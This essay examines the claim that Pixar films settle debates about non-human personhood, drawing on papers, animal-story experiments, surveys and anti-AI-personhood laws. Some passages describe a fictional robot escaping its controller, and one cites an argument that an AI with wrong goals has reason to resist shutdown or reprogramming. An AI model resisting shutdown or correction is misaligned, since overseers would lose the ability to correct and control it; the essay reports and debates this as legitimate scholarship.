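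Similarly, Nelson notes that no Pixar film has tried to show what the world would be like through non-human eyes. *Ratatouille* perhaps comes closest, when flavors appear as colored shapes dancing around Remy, but a human gourmet could have the same experience. The omission hardly matters for Remy, who wants what any ambitious cook wants, but it matters more for Woody, who insists that toys exist for the child's sake. It is unclear whether respecting Woody as a person would mean freeing him from Andy or letting him serve. Schwitzgebel and Garza's list of baffling cases includes intelligent machines designed to be cheerfully suicidal slaves. Nelson suggests that Pixar's ethical project, if it has one, is to make us feel responsible, and slightly guilty, toward the animals and objects in our care, though we can feel that way about a dog without thinking it is a person.

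### Syndrome and his robot

Munkittrick discusses *The Incredibles* without mentioning its villain, Syndrome, who is a hard case for his argument. As a boy, Syndrome idolizes Mr. Incredible, who refuses to take him on as a sidekick. Syndrome has no inborn powers, so he invents his own, beginning with rocket boots. This makes him a better example of a transhuman than the family, who were born with theirs. As an adult, he kills superheroes to perfect a fighting robot, which he plans to set loose on a city so he can pose as the hero who stops it. Once he is old and has had his fun, he plans to sell his inventions so that everyone can be super and powers no longer make anyone special.

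None of this contradicts the first premise. Syndrome has power and treats people abominably, so he shows as clearly as the family does that character matters more than power. But he is hard to reconcile with the claim that the film defends human enhancement. The heroes inherit their powers, while the man who builds his own, and would eventually share them, dies. A defender of enhancement could fairly ask why Pixar gave this plan to a murderer. *Pixar's Class Problem* reads Syndrome as a radical egalitarian. His plan might well make people more equal, though his motive is spite.

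Syndrome's robot learns as it fights. It works out that he controls it from a device on his wrist and shoots the device off. FuturePundit worried about a similar case, machines that escape their ethical programming. The blogger argued that social animals probably have some instinct to return a favor, but that a machine might have none.

The objection confuses whether a being deserves consideration with whether it is safe to trust. A patient with a dangerous infection may need to be quarantined but is still a person, and a toaster deserves no consideration even though it is fairly safe. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, apply this distinction to hypothetical AI persons under American law. They compare a switch that suspends a machine and preserves its state to quarantine and pre-trial detention, which limit a person's liberty to protect the public. Permanent deletion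 would be much harder to justify. They conclude that the law could require an off-switch even in a machine with a right to continued existence, though they don't think current language models qualify for such a right.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that rights could even create some of the reciprocity that FuturePundit found missing. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals will want to switch it off or reprogram it, and the AI has reason to resist. Each side then does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, the two sides could make many small trades that benefit both, and the prospect of more trade would be worth more than winning a fight. The AIs wouldn't have to be conscious or fond of us. But humans would need to have something the AIs wanted, and Salib and Goldstein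 admit that a catastrophic conflict could still happen.

The answers to the two questions can also conflict in practice. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) summarizes an argument by Long, Sebo and Sims that keeping AI safe is in tension with treating it well. Many standard safety tests deceive a model about its situation, which would be ethically doubtful if the model had interests.

### Human exceptionalism

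Wesley J. Smith rejects the first premise. *The Trouble With Transhumanism*, his article in the religious magazine First Things, responds to Munkittrick's July piece, but its reasoning also applies to the Pixar essay. If rights depend on personhood rather than on being human, he argues, the value of a human life becomes relative. In July, Smith had argued that putting a toddler and a parrot on the same moral level would not protect the parrot and would take away the toddler's right to life.

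That is a serious worry about the July article's sliding scale of rights. It is less serious for the Pixar argument, in which certain traits are enough for a person's rights, but beings without those traits can have the same rights on other grounds. A newborn has little character, but it has a future and a family, and Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that both may count. The remark about the toddler is also a prediction about how people would behave, and Smith gives no evidence for it there.

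Smith also argues, in First Things' *AI Machines*, that machines could only mimic sentience. He says we could damage a robot but could no more harm it than we could harm a toaster, a comparison he had already used in 2009. If he is right, a sentient robot like WALL-E is impossible, but his argument doesn't affect Remy, who is a rat. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that nobody has shown this limit applies to every possible artificial being, including any that engineers might grow from living tissue.

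But Smith puts humans at the top of a moral hierarchy, above even a robot that could feel. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, traces the American tradition of reserving such rights for humans to beliefs about how humans were created. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that a god who gave a lower status to a being with the same mind and relationships as a human would be morally deficient. A believer may not accept that, and no further fact about WALL-E would settle the disagreement. The believer still has to say what should happen to a friend who turns out to have been built in a factory but is otherwise the person everyone knew the day before.

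## Whether films change who counts as a person

Munkittrick's claim that Pixar "has settled the personhood debate before it arrives" is a prediction about people, many of whom were still children in 2011. For it to come true, viewers have to absorb the idea that a person need not be human, keep it into adulthood, and apply it to real animals and machines as well as cartoon ones. Enough of them have to do so for policy to change. He offers no evidence for any of this. He points out that hundreds of millions of people have seen the films, many of them as children, but that is only the number who could have picked up the idea.

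Munkittrick also calls the seeds of the idea "subconscious", which makes the claim hard to test by asking people, since someone could have learned about personhood from *Ratatouille* without realizing it. But if the idea is going to determine how societies treat robots, it must eventually affect what people say, buy or vote for, so it is reasonable to look for evidence there.

Elsewhere in the essay Munkittrick is more cautious. He writes that the films supply "the narratives necessary to convince the world", and that a new kind of mind will need "brave souls on both sides", which implies that the debate is not over and people still need convincing. This cautious claim, that the films give one side some good stories to use, is much easier to believe.

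*Pixar's Class Problem* doubted that audiences were so "clueless and passive", and found it odd that anyone would welcome cultural brainwashing. It also said that settling a debate in advance sounded like censorship, but that is a worry only if the films change viewers' minds. Edroso quotes Glenn Reynolds's low opinion of movies as moral guides, but this also does little to show whether films change minds, because people often take guidance from poor sources. FuturePundit evidently thought the films did.

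The Christian blogger who discussed the essay in 2014 thought that stories affect us most through what they take for granted. This fits Pixar quite well, since the audience never hears an argument that Remy has a mind but has to assume he does to follow the plot.

### Experiments with animal stories

The best historical precedent is *Black Beauty*, Anna Sewell's 1877 novel about a working horse. According to *Human Minds and Animal Stories* (Małecki and Sorokowski, 2019), readers wrote angry letters to newspapers, joined humane societies and pressed politicians to act, and some of the cruel practices became illegal. Viewers of *WALL-E* have no such specific practices to oppose. The horses also gained only protection from cruelty, which is much less than the rights of a person.

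We can't know what would have happened without the book, but an experiment can compare readers with non-readers. *Literary Fiction Influences Attitudes Toward Animal Welfare* (Małecki, Pawłowski and Sorokowski, 2016) describes one. At the researchers' request, Marek Krajewski, a bestselling Polish crime writer, put a scene of cruelty to a monkey into his next novel. He then announced a quiz on Facebook that let fans read an extract before publication. The researchers randomly gave 1,833 readers either the monkey scene or one of similar length without animals. Everyone then answered 53 questions, supposedly about the personality and opinions of Krajewski's readers, with seven about animals hidden among them. On those seven, scored from 7 to 49 in total, readers of the monkey scene averaged 33.2 and the others 31.7.

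That difference is small. The choice of text accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores, while the reader's sex accounted for 9% and keeping a pet for 7%. Małecki and colleagues also admit that the scene may only have brought animals to readers' minds, an effect psychologists call priming. The statement closest to Munkittrick's subject, that apes should have rights similar to human rights, scored lowest of the seven items. Readers' agreement with it averaged 2.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the statement that cheap food doesn't justify keeping animals in poor conditions.

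Małecki and Sorokowski also tested a story closer to a Pixar film than the torture scene was. They gave one group of students a story by the horse trainer Mark Rashid about how, as a teenager, he and an unfamiliar horse came to understand each other through small gestures. It is rather like the scene by the river in which Linguini notices that Remy is answering him. The researchers expected the story to have some effect, though less than a story of suffering. They found it had "zero influence" on attitudes to animal welfare, and got the same result when they repeated the experiment.

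The researchers also toned down an account of a horse slaughterhouse that had changed attitudes in an earlier experiment, and the milder version had no effect. When they compared three versions of the account, the cruelest changed attitudes most. The groups were small (the first experiment divided 108 students among three), so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes stories of friendship between species will change minds.

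In a group of 62 high-school students, those who had read the monkey scene were still more concerned about animals a week later than those who had read about particle physics. But in a survey of 410 people who already knew Krajewski's work, the 99 who had read the new novel after two months showed no more change than the 311 who hadn't. These people chose whether to read it, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one.

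Małecki and Sorokowski conclude that the effect lasts only if people encounter such stories regularly. Munkittrick's defenders could cite this, since children watch the same Pixar film over and over and then get a new one. An experiment with a three-page extract can't reproduce that repeated exposure.

Petterson, Currie and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare and pro-social behaviour*, tried to repeat the Polish findings with British readers and registered their predictions in advance. They also asked whether readers would give £1 of their payment to an animal charity. In the table, d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

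| Readers | Texts compared | Concern for animals | Willingness to donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 363 | Fiction, a true story and a factual description, all about a monkey | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 243 | The same fiction and an article about dark matter | Higher after the fiction (d = 0.35) | Higher after the fiction |
| 184 | A more violent version of the fiction and an unrelated text | No significant difference (d = 0.01) | Lower after the fiction |
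| 290 | Fiction and a true story, each about a monkey or a lizard | Higher after the fiction (3% of variation) | No significant difference |

Petterson and colleagues suggest that any effect may be too small, or too sensitive to the details of the experiment, to measure reliably. They add that British readers were already so concerned about animals that there was little room for an increase.

The first experiment in the table fits Munkittrick's prediction least well. People who read the fiction felt considerably more for the monkey in it than people who read the factual description, but they were no more concerned about animals in general. His prediction depends on concern spreading from one lovable character to a whole class of real beings. The last experiment supports him more, because fiction about either species raised concern for monkeys, lizards and even nature as a whole, though it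 didn't make readers more willing to give up £1.

### What audiences did after *Finding Nemo*

There is evidence of how people behaved after two of Pixar's films. After *Finding Nemo* came out in 2003, news organizations around the world reported a rush to buy clownfish, Nemo's species, and the supposed rush became known as the Nemo effect. Militz and Foale (2017) checked import and export figures in *The "Nemo Effect"* and found little sign that fans had bought wild-caught clownfish in the first year and a half after the film's release.

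*Did the movie Finding Dory increase demand for blue tang fish?* (Veríssimo, Anderson and Tlusty, 2019) examined the 2016 sequel, whose heroine is a blue tang. The researchers used figures for similar fish to estimate how many searches and imports there would have been without the film. In the week after its release, people searched Google for the blue tang's scientific name about 2.1 times as often as expected, although the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 4.6. Searches returned to normal within about two months. A large American wholesaler imported 0.8 times as many blue tangs as expected in the month after the release. Attendance at 20 American aquariums was almost exactly what the researchers expected from past attendance.

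These studies don't quite test Munkittrick's claim, because buying a fish is hardly a sign of regarding it as a person. In *Finding Nemo*, a diver takes a fish from a reef and puts him in a tank, so a viewer persuaded by the film would presumably buy fewer fish. Veríssimo and colleagues mention that imports of blue tang fell substantially in the years after the film's release. That could support the essay, but the older records are too sparse to show whether the film contributed to the fall. The search data do show that a Pixar film can quickly attract interest that soon fades.

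*Finding Nemo* did have one effect on policy toward real fish, mainly because people believed exaggerated reports of its influence. According to Veríssimo and colleagues, press reports of a Nemo effect led to public pressure, and several places in the Pacific restricted fishing for the aquarium trade. The restrictions hurt local livelihoods and did very little for conservation.

### Opinion about artificial minds

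In 2021, the Sentience Institute, a research group, began the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys of how Americans regard AI. Moral concern that year was already higher than the researchers had predicted. In 2023, 71% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for them. These results are fairly encouraging for Munkittrick, since most respondents knew sentient AIs only from fiction or speculation. But the debate isn't settled. More respondents supported respect than legal rights, much as Krajewski's readers wanted decent treatment for animals but not human rights for apes.

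People also disagree about whether such beings are possible. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) reports that nearly 40% of Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey thought sentient AI was possible, less than a quarter thought it impossible, and 19% believed some existing AIs were already sentient. It describes such figures as uncertain because a similar Sentience Institute survey, about factory farming, failed to replicate.

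Surveys found that moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023. Growing up with Pixar films is a poor explanation, since adults in both years had grown up with much the same films. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a likelier cause, though the surveys can't prove it.

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* also describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which participants had a short conversation with a language model instructed to persuade them that harming digital humans would be as bad as harming ordinary ones. Their moral concern rose significantly, which suggests that people's views are still easy to change and that the films they watched as children haven't fixed them very firmly. The experiment used open argument rather than a story, so it doesn't show how *WALL-E* affects viewers.

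If younger adults were more supportive of AI rights than older ones, that would not show that Pixar's films were the cause. The two groups also differ in religion, politics, schooling and how much they talk to chatbots, and some younger adults may change their minds as they age. The generation that saw *WALL-E* also saw many other films with lovable robots.

A better comparison would be between people of the same age who saw many Pixar films and those who saw few, though parents who keep their children away from Pixar probably differ from other parents in other ways. Even elaborate statistical adjustments can leave differences unexplained. When the Sentience Institute compared a representative sample with users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, the Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences.

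### Laws against AI persons

Munkittrick correctly expected these issues to move from fiction into "politics and policy". They are not settled, and some of the first laws rule out the non-human personhood he hoped for. Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, so it would exclude Remy, WALL-E and Woody.

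For *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Kalantry (2025) asked two of the legislators for their reasons. Idaho senator Tammy Nichols replied that natural rights are rooted in human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms", and that giving machines the same standing as humans or corporations would confuse the courts. Representative Brooks of Utah had told his colleagues during the debate that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". He told Kalantry that AI might eventually show human-like features but still wouldn't be a person.

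This is human exceptionalism, the opposite of the lesson Munkittrick thinks the films have taught. Kalantry finds it inconsistent because both states still treat corporations as legal persons. A defender of the essay could reply that these laws come too early to count against it. Someone who was five when *Toy Story* came out in 1995 is only about 36 now, and the people who grew up with Pixar don't yet run many legislatures.

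Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further. Ehrett, writing in April 2026 against AI personhood, calls it the most notable of the measures that legislators have begun to develop. It would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood and states that no AI system shall "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The bill would decide by law that no real machine has an inner life, much as Pixar's writers can decide that a fictional robot does.

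Some lawyers are more open to AI personhood. Ehrett quotes Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, who has asked whether a sentient AI might have rights to free speech and free association, or a right against unreasonable searches. In 2017 the European Parliament considered making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Technologists objected strongly, and the idea has not appeared in later resolutions. No court had granted personhood to an AI when Kalantry wrote.

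Courts have, however, considered animals in cases that come close to testing Munkittrick's argument. In the mid-2010s the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, on the ground that they were legal persons whose owners were detaining them unlawfully. Its lawyers argued that chimpanzees are self-aware, pursue goals, understand that others have minds and punish those who break the group's rules. Much of this overlaps with Munkittrick's list of the characteristics of a person. The chimpanzees lost because an appeal court held that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties or answer for their actions, although a judge on the state's highest court wrote that the treatment of intelligent animals was "a deep dilemma of ethics and policy".

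Ehrett thinks AI might succeed where the chimpanzees failed, because it has much more money behind it. If so, AI companies' interests may matter more than anything their customers saw as children. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide after using Character.AI's chatbots sued the company. Its lawyers argued that the constitutional right to free speech is not limited to human speakers.

Ehrett and Kalantry start from very different premises, but both fear that personhood for AI would make it harder for injured people to sue the companies responsible. Pixar's films don't raise this concern, as no character in them wants a robot to be a person so that its manufacturer can avoid paying damages.

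Kalantry and Ehrett also both use science fiction to explain their positions. Kalantry opposes personhood for current AI but would reconsider for machines that could suffer like the replicants, the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. Ehrett opens with "Robbie", Isaac Asimov's 1940 story about a girl and the robot who saves her life, and grants that readers come to see the robot as a sort of person. In the rest of the report, Ehrett argues for treating AI as a tool.
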